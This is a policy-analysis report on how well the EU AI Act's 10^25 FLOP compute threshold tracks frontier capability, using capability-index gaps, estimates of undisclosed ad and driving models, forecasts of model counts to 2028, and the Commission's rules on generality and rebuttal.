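The simplest way to measure how far a model is behind the frontier is to compare its training compute with that of the largest run. In mid-2025 the largest run was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Of the 25 listed models with a compute estimate, 19 had less than a tenth of Grok-3's compute and 12 had less than a twentieth, including Mistral Large 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

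These counts depend on a single estimate, the one for Grok-3's training compute. If we use Epoch's lower 2026 figure and change nothing else, the number of models below a twentieth falls from 12 to 8.

Training compute is also a poor guide to ability when models come from different years. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, took 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is about a 23rd of GPT-4's compute and less than a tenth of the EU threshold that GPT-4 exceeds. Phi-4 still scores higher on the ECI, at 131.0 against GPT-4's 125.8.

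### Behind the frontier by capability

The ECI allows a more direct comparison. Its points have no natural meaning, but the pace of progress gives a sense of scale. OpenAI's o3 had the top score, 147.1, when it came out in April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 Pro had the top score, 161.3. At that rate, a gap of 14 points was about a year of progress at the frontier, and 10 points was between eight and nine months.

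The table covers the 20 language models on the mid-2025 list that have scores, plus the three newer models with compute estimates above 10^25 FLOP. For the 20, it uses the best version available by the end of May 2025, just after the newest models on the list came out. The gap at release compares a model's first scored version with the leading model at the time. The last column compares each model with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and Epoch scored at 167.

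| Model | ECI score | Gap at release | Gap at end of May 2025 | Gap in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Led | Not yet out | 17 |
| o3 | 147.1 | Led | 0 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 147.1 | 0.9 | Not yet out | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | Led | 2.2 | 22 |
| Qwen3-Max | 144.2 | 5.8 | Not yet out | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 24 |
| o1 | 142.7 | Led | 4.4 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 25 |
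| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 25 |
| Grok-3 | 139.1 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 28 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 137.5 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 135.6 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 134.3 | Led | 12.8 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.7 | 1.7 | 14.4 | 34 |
| Grok-2 | 130.8 | No score | 16.3 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 129.2 | Led | 17.9 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | 1.0 | 18.1 | 38 |
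| Mistral Large 2 | 128.7 | 2.5 | 18.4 | 38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | Led | 19.5 | 39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | Led | 20.2 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | Led | 21.3 | 41 |
| Mistral Large | 120.8 | 5.0 | 26.3 | 46 |

How many of these models count as behind depends on the margin:

| Margin behind the leader | End of May 2025 (20 models) | September 2026 (23 models) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 points | 15 (75%) | 23 (100%) |
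| More than 10 points | 11 (55%) | 23 (100%) |
| More than 15 points | 8 (40%) | 23 (100%) |
| More than 20 points | 3 (15%) | 20 (87%) |
| More than 30 points | 0 | 11 (48%) |

For 2025, the share of models counted as behind the frontier can be almost anything between 15% and 75%, depending on the margin chosen. It also depends on the date. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, an enhanced version of o3 that scores 148.0. That moved GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 from just under 10 points behind to just over, which raised the number of models more than 10 points behind from 11 of 20 to 13 of 20.

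Epoch gives an uncertainty interval for each model's score, which helps in choosing a sensible margin. At the end of May 2025, o3's interval ran from 144.4 to 153.0 and overlapped with those of five other models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, o1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The remaining 14 models (70%) did not overlap, and the closest, Grok-3, was 8 points behind. A margin of 5 points is therefore too small to show a real difference, but 10 points is fairly safe.

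Ten of the 30 listed language models have no ECI score, but most of them were almost certainly behind too. A model needed 137.1 points to be within 10 of o3, and no model in Epoch's table reached that until o1 in December 2024. Eight of the ten came out earlier: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro, Nemotron-4 and Metabrain. Adding them to the 11 scored models that were behind gives 19 of 30. If the other two, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were also behind, the total is 21. So about two thirds of the language models above the threshold were more than 10 points behind the leader in mid-2025.

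By 23 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out 11 points ahead of GPT-5, every scored model had fallen more than 10 points behind. This result is less dramatic than it looks because it leaves out the current flagship models, for which Epoch has no compute estimates. If a dozen of them exceed 10^25 FLOP and are close to the frontier, the share behind falls from 23 of 23 to 23 of 35, or about two thirds again.

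Some models below the threshold now beat older ones above it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, just under the threshold, scores 149.7, and Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scores 148.4. Both beat 22 of the 23 models in the table, all except GPT-5. A company that still offers GPT-4 has a model above the threshold that scores more than 20 points lower than free models below it.

### Overtaken, always behind, or never released

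Nine of the 23 scored models led the index when they were first scored. GPT-4 led for about a year, longer than any model since, and Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and o1 all led after it. For these models, the 10^25 FLOP threshold worked as lawmakers intended at the time of release. They became over-inclusion cases only because newer models overtook them.

Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never led the index, but each was about one point from the top at release. That gap is well within the index's error, so it would be hard to call either model behind the frontier then.

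GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro were 5 to 7 points behind the leading model when they were released, and in each case the leader was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's revised compute estimate is the second-highest in the 2026 table, yet the model didn't match o1.

A few models were behind the frontier from the start and came from developers with smaller ambitions or budgets. Mistral Large, released in February 2024, scored 5 points below GPT-4, which was then almost a year old. The interval for Mistral Large's score is wide (114.9 to 128.2), so the true gap could be small, but there is no sign that it ever matched the best models.

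Inflection-2 has no ECI score, but Inflection AI called it "the second most capable LLM in the world today". Its successor, Inflection-2.5, reached about 94% of GPT-4's average performance in the company's own tests, a year after GPT-4 came out.

Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, mainly to produce synthetic training data, and compared it with other open models. It has general capabilities, but Nvidia wasn't trying to beat GPT-4o with it.

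These four models are at the bottom of the list, with estimates between 1.0 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 would have excluded all of them, but it would also have excluded Claude 3 Opus, which led the index in March 2024 with an estimated 1.6 × 10^25. So no compute threshold separates the models that reached the frontier from those that never did, even among models released within a few months of each other.

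At least two listed models, Metabrain and Llama 4 Behemoth, may never have been released to the public. Meta does not appear to have released Behemoth, which was still in training in mid-2025. A year later it was missing from the ECI table, which does include Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, with a score of 154.6. Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, in April 2025, but Epoch estimates that both used less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

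Epoch's database records how people can access each model but has no field for withdrawal dates, so models that nobody can use any more stay on the list. The list therefore includes more old models above the threshold than are still in service, although the public data don't show how many more.

### Can a model behind the frontier still be dangerous?

GPT-4 can do everything in 2026 that it could do in 2023, including anything that worried people then. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone write malicious code, a model with that skill can still help even when newer models write it better.

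Further training can also improve an old model with little extra compute. By Epoch AI's figures, turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 raised total compute by only about 6%, from 3.3 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and raised the ECI score from 133.0 to 139.7. At the recent pace of the frontier, that gain would take nearly six months. Anyone with enough chips could try something similar with Llama 3.1 405B, since Meta published its parameters and can't recall the copies.

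A model far behind the leader can still be the one that most people use. Epoch notes that GPT-4o powered ChatGPT from mid-2024 into 2025. At the end of May 2025 it was 18 points behind o3, a gap equal to more than a year of progress, but a fault in GPT-4o would have affected far more people than a fault in most of the models ahead of it.

The reply is that the AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, and GPT-4o was no longer among them by mid-2025. On this view, a law meant to cover every model able to do serious harm would have set a fixed level of ability, and the EU chose not to. That choice has some logic, because removing an old model does little to stop someone who wants to misuse AI if much stronger models are freely available.

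That argument works for misuse but not for accidents. Someone planning a cyberattack will look for the strongest model available, while an ordinary user takes whatever their app provides. The case for keeping an old model under the rules is therefore strongest for a model like GPT-4o at its peak, when it had an enormous number of users. It is weakest for a model like Inflection-2, which was never a leader and which newer models below the threshold overtook long ago. Training compute doesn't separate these two kinds of model. The estimate for GPT-4o is about four times the estimate for Inflection-2, but Claude 3 Opus, a former leader, is much closer to Inflection-2 than to GPT-4o.

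## How far could the true mix differ from the public record, now and by 2028?

The counts so far leave out models that developers never announced. Epoch AI expects the largest models of the day to become public anyway. That is reasonable for chatbots, because a company has to reveal a chatbot to sell it, but a company that builds a model for its own use doesn't have to reveal it.

Other models are public, but their developers say too little for anyone to estimate the compute. In 2023, for example, Epoch AI knew of 70 notable models with a new training run and had compute figures for 44. Many of the missing figures are for general language models, so the gaps in the record don't all involve the same kind of model.

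### An advertising model that may exceed 10^25 FLOP

The most likely hidden narrow models are recommendation models, which predict what a person will click on or buy. Social networks and online shops use them to choose posts, products and advertisements. Epoch's description of its mid-2025 search does not mention recommendation models.

Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is the best documented candidate. Meta (2025) describes it as the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation, trained at the scale of a large language model. It learns from ad content and from people's activity on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), Meta trains it on several thousand of the latest chips at 20–25% utilisation. Meta doesn't give the exact number of chips or the length of a run.

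The chips are probably Nvidia B200s, since PyTorch's *Generalized Dot-Product Attention* describes tests of GEM's software on B200s in Meta's clusters, with power capped at 750 watts. Meta's fastest routine reached 1.145 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic with the chip's arithmetic units about 97% busy, which suggests a ceiling of about 1.2 × 10^15 at that power. Nvidia rates an uncapped B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15, nearly twice as high, and it isn't clear which figure Meta uses to calculate utilisation.

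The table multiplies the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. The chip numbers are guesses at what "several thousand" means, so the results are estimates and not figures from Meta.

| Case | Chips | Utilisation | Speed per chip (FLOP per second) | After 30 days (FLOP) | After 100 days (FLOP) | Days to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,000 | 20% | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 161 |
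| Middle | 5,000 | 22.5% | 1.7 × 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 61 |
| High | 8,000 | 25% | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 26 |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest recent language-model training runs lasted about 100 days. If Meta trains one version of GEM for that long, its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP in the middle and high cases but not in the low one. GEM therefore plausibly exceeds the threshold, with perhaps slightly better than even odds.

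A rough check based on the training data gives a similar answer. GEM has trillions of parameters, but most are in lookup tables, from which the model uses only a few rows per example. The parameters used in most of the arithmetic number in the billions. If there are 5 billion of them, the usual formula gives 3 × 10^10 FLOP per token for training. Meta (2026) reports that running another of its ad models takes on the order of 10^10 FLOP per token, and training takes about three times as much computation as running, so 5 billion is at least in the right range.

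At that rate, GEM would need about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. A person's activity history takes up anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens. If each example had 3,000 tokens, GEM would need about 110 billion examples. Meta records billions of interactions between people and ads every day, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Most of Meta's published work on ad models is on a far smaller scale than GEM, so GEM is probably not typical of ad models, even at Meta. The scaling experiments in *LLaTTE* (2026), another Meta ads project, used 128 H100s and 30 billion examples for each version of the model. Even at their full rated speed, those chips would take two and a half years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

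GEM was also probably below the threshold when Epoch compiled its list. Meta says that GEM's training compute grew fourfold in the 12 months to August 2026 and that utilisation doubled. The rest of the growth presumably came from more chips, as PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* reports that the cluster doubled in size in the last quarter of 2025. In the middle case, a 100-day run a year earlier would have taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

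Meta has good reason to keep going, since it credits GEM with 5% more ad conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025 and 3% more on Facebook's main feed. Meta's paper *Kunlun* (2026) describes a new design for recommendation models that raised utilisation from 17% to 37%. Meta now uses this design in its major ad models. At 37%, the middle case would reach 10^25 FLOP in 37 days instead of 61.

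GEM would be hard to count even if Meta published everything. Meta keeps training it on new data after launch, so its total compute keeps growing. Meta also uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that choose the ads people see. Some of them learn only from GEM's predictions, while others reuse parts of its parameters. Epoch's rule would count the whole family as one training run. A rule that counted each smaller model separately and included GEM's compute in its total would make Meta's ad models outnumber all the language models on the list. That rule seems hard to justify for models that only learn from GEM's predictions, but easier to justify for those that reuse its parameters.

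### Driving models

The case for a hidden driving model is weaker. The software that steers a car has to run on a computer in the car, so it can't be very large. A model with a billion parameters would need about 100 million hours of footage to reach 10^25 FLOP, not counting attention, if it divided video into tokens as finely as Movie Gen does at its highest resolution, about 4,600 a second. That is five times the raw video that Nvidia collected for its first Cosmos models.

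A company could also train a much larger model in a data centre and use it to train the one in the car. At 30 billion parameters, the footage needed falls to about 3.3 million hours, or about 420,000 hours of driving with eight cameras per car. A developer with a few thousand cars could collect that in months. This shows only that such a model is feasible, since a developer might find a tenth of the footage sufficient.

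The closest public figure for a driving model is Epoch's estimate of 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the robot and driving version of Cosmos. If that version used a third of the Cosmos family's compute, instead of the fifth Epoch assumed, the figure would be 1.03 × 10^25, just above the threshold. So a driving model above the threshold is possible in 2026, but the case for one is weaker than the case for an ad model.

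### How many hidden models would change the picture?

Suppose that all three video generators on the mid-2025 list really exceed the threshold, and count them as narrow and the 30 language models as general. If h narrow models and g general models are missing, the true share is:

narrow share = (3 + h) / (33 + h + g)

If the public record is missing no general models, five hidden narrow models would raise narrow models' share above 20% (8 of 38), and 12 would raise it to a third (15 of 45). Narrow models would become the majority only if 28 were hidden (31 of 61), or 26 if Aramco Metabrain is counted as narrow.

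Every missing general model raises the requirement, as the table shows.

| Hidden general models | Hidden narrow models for 20% | For 33% | For a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| 10 | 7 | 17 | 38 |
| 30 | 12 | 27 | 58 |

Narrow models are very unlikely to be the majority. That would require 28 hidden models, which means one undisclosed run at each of 28 companies with thousands of spare chips, or several runs each at fewer companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If Meta is right that GEM is the largest recommendation model in the industry, and GEM is close to the threshold, few rival recommendation models can be above the threshold. But Meta can't see what its competitors run internally, and a large Chinese shopping or video company could have a model of similar size.

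There could plausibly be about five hidden narrow models, such as GEM, a second large model at Meta or a competitor, one or two video generators and a driving model.

General models are probably missing from the public record in larger numbers, because the companies that train them have so much compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. At 40% utilisation, 1% of those chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP run every 17 days, or about 21 a year.

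OpenAI doesn't necessarily have 21 secret models. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that experiments are essential before a lab commits to a long and costly pre-training run (Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). Most of these experiments are presumably much smaller than the run they prepare for, and nobody uses the ones a lab discards. But the leading companies' 2026 flagship models are in use, and Epoch has no compute figures for them.

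The public total is now 36 models, and still only three are narrow. If ten general models and five narrow ones are missing from it, the true narrow share is 8 of 51, or 16%. If 20 general and five narrow are missing, it is 13%. A narrow share of 5% to 20% seems credible for late 2026, and the main reason to go higher would be evidence of several more models like GEM.

### What the forecasts say about the total

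The main forecast for the EU threshold is from Kumar and Manning, who published it through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in April 2025. They don't extrapolate the number of models directly. They forecast how much compute the world will have and then divide it among models:

1. Total compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, the growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023, and 3.4, a published forecast that gets three times the weight.
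2. Training of released models gets 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.
3. The largest model of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest share about 90% of the training compute. The group ten times smaller gets roughly a tenth as much, and so on down.
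5. The program draws models at random from each size group until it has spent the group's compute, then counts those above the threshold.

Kumar and Manning ran these steps 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The result depends heavily on the third step, which sets the largest model's share of the year's compute. If that model uses half, at most one other developer can match it, but if it uses a twentieth, up to 20 developers can train at the same scale.

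The table compares their results with the public record. It gives the median, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Forecast above 10^25 | On the public record | Forecast above 10^26 | On the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 36 | 7 (3–11) | 4 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 36 by October | 24 (12–38) | 4 by October |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | | 47 (27–81) | |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | | 81 (45–148) | |

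Epoch AI used a different method for its May 2025 projection. It forecast the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, projecting that it would grow 4.6 times a year. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below the largest as it had been since 2010, and sampled a growing number of notable models from that distribution. This gave about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. The low and high scenarios gave 10 and 80 models for 2027, and about 60 and 500 for 2030.

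The two projections are close for the end of 2026, at 24 and 30 models, but for the end of 2027 Epoch's figure is well above GovAI's median of 47. They share a weakness, because both are based on Epoch's database of notable models.

Kumar and Manning tested their method by "forecasting" 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within the 90% intervals. This result gives limited support because the inputs came partly from the same years, and because no model exceeded 10^25 FLOP until 2023, so only one year of the test covers that threshold.

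### What has happened since

At the end of 2025, the public record was below GovAI's median but inside its interval. It is now well below the 2026 range. The record would need 15 more models by the end of December to reach the bottom of the range for 10^25 FLOP, and eight more to reach the bottom for 10^26. Epoch's projection of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP is about seven times the number on record, and even its low scenario is more than twice that number.

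Missing estimates could explain most of this, since the forecasts covered models with known compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. It also reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run would now be about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but its compute would not be public.

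The other possibility is that developers have done fewer very large runs than forecasters expected. Transformer reports that the big companies have invested heavily in making training more efficient. Grok 4 had the largest pre-training run of its time, but assessments did not rate it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so other companies had little reason to copy it. Public data isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations, and both are probably partly true.

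A real shortage of general models would raise the narrow models' share of the true mix, but a shortage of disclosure would not. Ten narrow models would be a fifth of the total if there are only about 40 general models above 10^25 FLOP, but a ninth if there are 80.

### Narrow models in 2028

Neither forecast separates models by type. The simplest assumption is that narrow models keep their mid-2025 share of 3 in 33. That would give 15 narrow models at GovAI's median for the end of 2028, and between 9 and 28 across the forecast's interval. But a share based on three uncertain models is a poor guide. If the 33 are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 2% to 24%.

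| Narrow share | If 103 models | If 165 models | If 306 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 9% (mid-2025) | 9 | 15 | 28 |
| 20% | 21 | 33 | 61 |
| 33% | 34 | 55 | 102 |

At the median, 132 of the 165 models would be new since mid-2025. For narrow models to make up 20% of all 165, 30 of the new models (23%) would have to be narrow. For narrow models to be the majority, 80 of the new models would have to be narrow.

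The share of narrow models depends most on video. If Google, Kuaishou, ByteDance and Nvidia each released one video model a year above the threshold from 2026 to 2028, they would add 12 narrow models to the three already listed, for a total of 15, the same as the constant-share forecast. If eight companies did so and six biology models also crossed the threshold, there would be 33 narrow models out of 165, or 20%. GovAI's forecast doesn't cover undisclosed ad and recommendation models, so ten of those would raise both counts, bringing the share to 43 of 175, about 25%.

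The share of narrow models would fall to around 3% if developers stopped making separate video models and added video to their general ones, because the combined models would count as general. Cosmos 3 is a step in that direction. So the number of narrow models in 2028 depends less on how much video people generate than on whether companies keep building separate models for it.

Robotics adds few models under Epoch's counting rule. If regulators counted each robot controller separately from the video model it is built on, a single video model above 10^25 FLOP could lead to dozens of narrow models that also exceed the threshold, and robotics would quickly overtake video.

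Few biology models are likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP before 2028. The protein model ESM3 took 10^24 FLOP, about half as much as EDEN, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). Even if the first biology model crosses the threshold in 2027, there could be perhaps a handful by the end of 2028. A commercial success, such as a drug that a company credits to a larger model, would bring more money into the field and could raise that number quickly.

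Falling compute costs push up the share of narrow models in every field. Epoch AI expects computing speed per dollar to improve about 1.3-fold a year, so a run that costs $14 million today would cost about $6 million three years later. That saving would matter little to OpenAI but might matter to a robotics or biotechnology company.

Judging by past models, this effect seems limited. In April 2024, training a model with 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which many companies could afford, and took about 1/500 of the compute of the largest known model. Yet only 7 of the 81 confirmed models above that level were trained on neither language nor text. GovAI's median forecast is that three models will exceed 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. The 10^25 level would then be at least 1,000 times below the frontier, a gap roughly as large as the one for 10^23 in 2024 or a little larger.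 If the mix develops the same way, around a tenth of the models above the EU threshold would be narrow.

The 2024 sample probably understates narrow models, though. Epoch AI also warns that at two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the true number of models could be four or more times its projection, because many aren't notable enough to enter its database. In-house models are especially likely to be left out. A narrow share of 10% to 20% in 2028 therefore seems a better guess than 9%. At GovAI's median, that range means about 17 to 33 narrow models.

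Kumar and Manning also modelled a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Counting only models within a factor of ten of the largest gives a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, instead of a total that keeps growing. Such a threshold would have excluded most narrow models so far. By the mid-2025 estimate, a tenth of Grok-3's compute was 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and all six listed models estimated at or above that level were general language models. An ad model like GEM would need several times more training compute to come near that level, and the threshold would be rising in the meantime.

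## Are narrow models burdened by compute-based rules in practice?

There is little sign so far that compute-based rules burden narrow models. As the European Commission reads the AI Act, its rules for general-purpose models do not cover most kinds of narrow model, however much compute their developers used. They do cover video generators, but the three on Epoch AI's list belong to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the same duties for their chatbots. The evidence is still limited, because the Commission could not enforce these rules before August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

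### What counts as general-purpose

The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP only for general-purpose models, and its definition of that term sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

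So the generality test, which should protect narrow models from a crude compute threshold, includes its own compute threshold, which is a hundred times lower. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data, and a recital of the Act treats models of that size as general. It gives particular weight to language because a model that can use language can also communicate, store knowledge and reason. It concedes that image and video generators usually have a narrower range of abilities, but includes them because they can make many kinds of pictures for many different tasks.

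The Commission's consultation draft was broader. It set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, with no condition on the type of output, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

The test is only indicative. A model that passes it is not general-purpose if it can competently do just a few narrow things, and an unusually versatile model may be general-purpose even if it fails. The guidelines give eight examples of models that are not general-purpose despite 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Two of them, for playing games and for modelling weather or physical systems, fail the test because they don't produce language, images or video from text. The other six pass the test but are too narrow. They transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair images, set lyrics to music or make sound effects.

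The table applies the test, without any exceptions, to models from earlier sections.

| Model | Output | Training compute (FLOP) | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | Video from text | Unknown, possibly above 10^25 | Yes |
| Aramco Metabrain | Text | About 10^25 | Yes |
| Movie Gen | Video from text | 3.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| GEM (Meta's ad model) | Predictions about ads | Possibly above 10^25 | No |
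| EDEN | DNA sequences | 1.95 × 10^24 | Probably not |
| AlphaGo Zero | Moves in Go | Above 10^23 | No |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Images from text | Below 10^23 | No |

GEM is the most important row in the table because the condition on output in the EU's rules excludes all ad and recommendation models. Undisclosed models of this kind could change the mix of models above 10^25 FLOP, but the EU's rules would not cover them.

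Biological models are harder to classify, because a protein or DNA sequence is a string of letters and might count as text. The Commission counts computer code as text but gives no biological model as an example. Its closest example is the model of physical systems, which it excludes. The 2026 paper *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues the other way. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, so the presumption of systemic risk would not apply to it even if it were general-purpose. According to the European Commission's published answers, the Commission would have to designate it individually, using criteria that include tested capabilities, the number of users and access to tools.

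The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so they matter most for now, although they don't bind companies or courts and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The Commission does not appear to have revised them, since its official page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had the July 2025 version in May 2026. A legal update from Mondaq (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake for 2025. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the amendments in force since 27 July 2026 mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and did not change the Act's core requirements.

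### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that the model will cross it. The deadline often falls before training ends, because the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main run starts. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it worked out the number.

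A provider that thinks its model poses no systemic risk can argue so in the same notification. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The European Commission wants to see test results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and recommends adding details such as the architecture, the training data and the types of input and output. It considers how the model compares with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards such as content filters don't help the provider's case, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a systemic risk and not as proof that there is none.

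If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission is inclined to refuse, the provider can see a draft of the decision and respond before it is final.

The main burden for a narrow model's provider is having to carry out all the duties while the Commission considers its argument against the classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a developer of a specialised model could do most of the work before learning that it didn't have to. Skipping the work would be risky, because the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, roughly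 the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

### Sora and Veo

A text-to-video generator passes the test for generality. Sora is about as likely as not to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and if it did, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk. Whether OpenAI could rebut that presumption depends on which models the Commission compares Sora with.

The Act refers to "the most advanced" general-purpose models. If that means the best of any type, OpenAI has a good case. A video generator can't write software or explain how to culture a virus, and the Commission has accepted that such models tend to have a narrower range of capabilities. If it means the best video generators, Google DeepMind would struggle to argue that Veo 3 was not among them when it came out. The first reading fits the wording better, but the Commission doesn't appear to have ruled on a case.

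Even on the first reading, the Commission has a reason to be careful. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale harms the rules cover, and realistic video could make such manipulation easier. The Commission can also designate a model for its impact, so a video app with hundreds of millions of users might qualify even if its capabilities were modest.

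The rules on labelling deepfakes, in force since 2 August 2026, suit a video generator better than the additional duties for systemic risk. Those duties would mostly deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, which a model that only makes video is unlikely to pose.

Smaller media generators also come under the compute rules, at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. In July 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. That is between six and ten times as many as on its list for 10^25. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists their providers' duties as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. For a company like Runway or Luma, these duties are a more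 immediate burden than any rule tied to 10^25, although documentation and copyright rules make sense for a model trained on other people's films.

### Aramco Metabrain

Metabrain generates text and was trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP, so it also passes the generality test despite its focus on the oil business. According to a Commission document reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), a model can be general-purpose even if its developer tuned it to be particularly good at one task.

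However, the rules apply only to models that a company supplies on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Aramco presented Metabrain as a tool for its own operations and Epoch lists it as unreleased, so there is little reason to think it is on sale in Europe. If it isn't, Aramco has nothing to notify.

Keeping a model in-house doesn't fully protect a company from the rules, though. The Act makes an exception for models used purely for internal processes, but the exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). This leaves the position of a model that never reaches a customer somewhat unclear. It would be clearer if Humain, the AI company in which Aramco has a stake, sold Metabrain to a European refinery, because that would put the model on the EU market.

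Aramco would then have one of the best arguments available, because the compute estimate is only 5% above the threshold, the Commission considers the size of the excess, and Metabrain was almost certainly well behind the leading models by mid-2025. Aramco could also sell the 70-billion-parameter version it was using by 2025, which probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train and so would not need an argument.

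### Overtaken chatbots

Every model on the mid-2025 list that reached the EU market did so before 2 August 2025. Under the transition described in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Act applies to such models only from 2 August 2027. Of the 36 models now on the public record, only GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max came out after 2 August 2025, GPT-5 a few days later and Qwen3-Max the following month. Most of the models over-included by the 10^25 FLOP threshold are chatbots, and these therefore haven't had to comply yet.

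Some models will never have to comply, because their providers can withdraw them before the rules apply. That is easy for a model that runs only on the provider's own computers, but harder for an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B, because copies stay in circulation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of open-source models may be exempt from some duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

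A provider that still offers an old model has a good chance of getting it excluded, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If OpenAI still offered GPT-4 in August 2027 and notified the Commission then, GPT-4 would be compared with the most advanced models of that month. By September 2026 it was already 41 points behind the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

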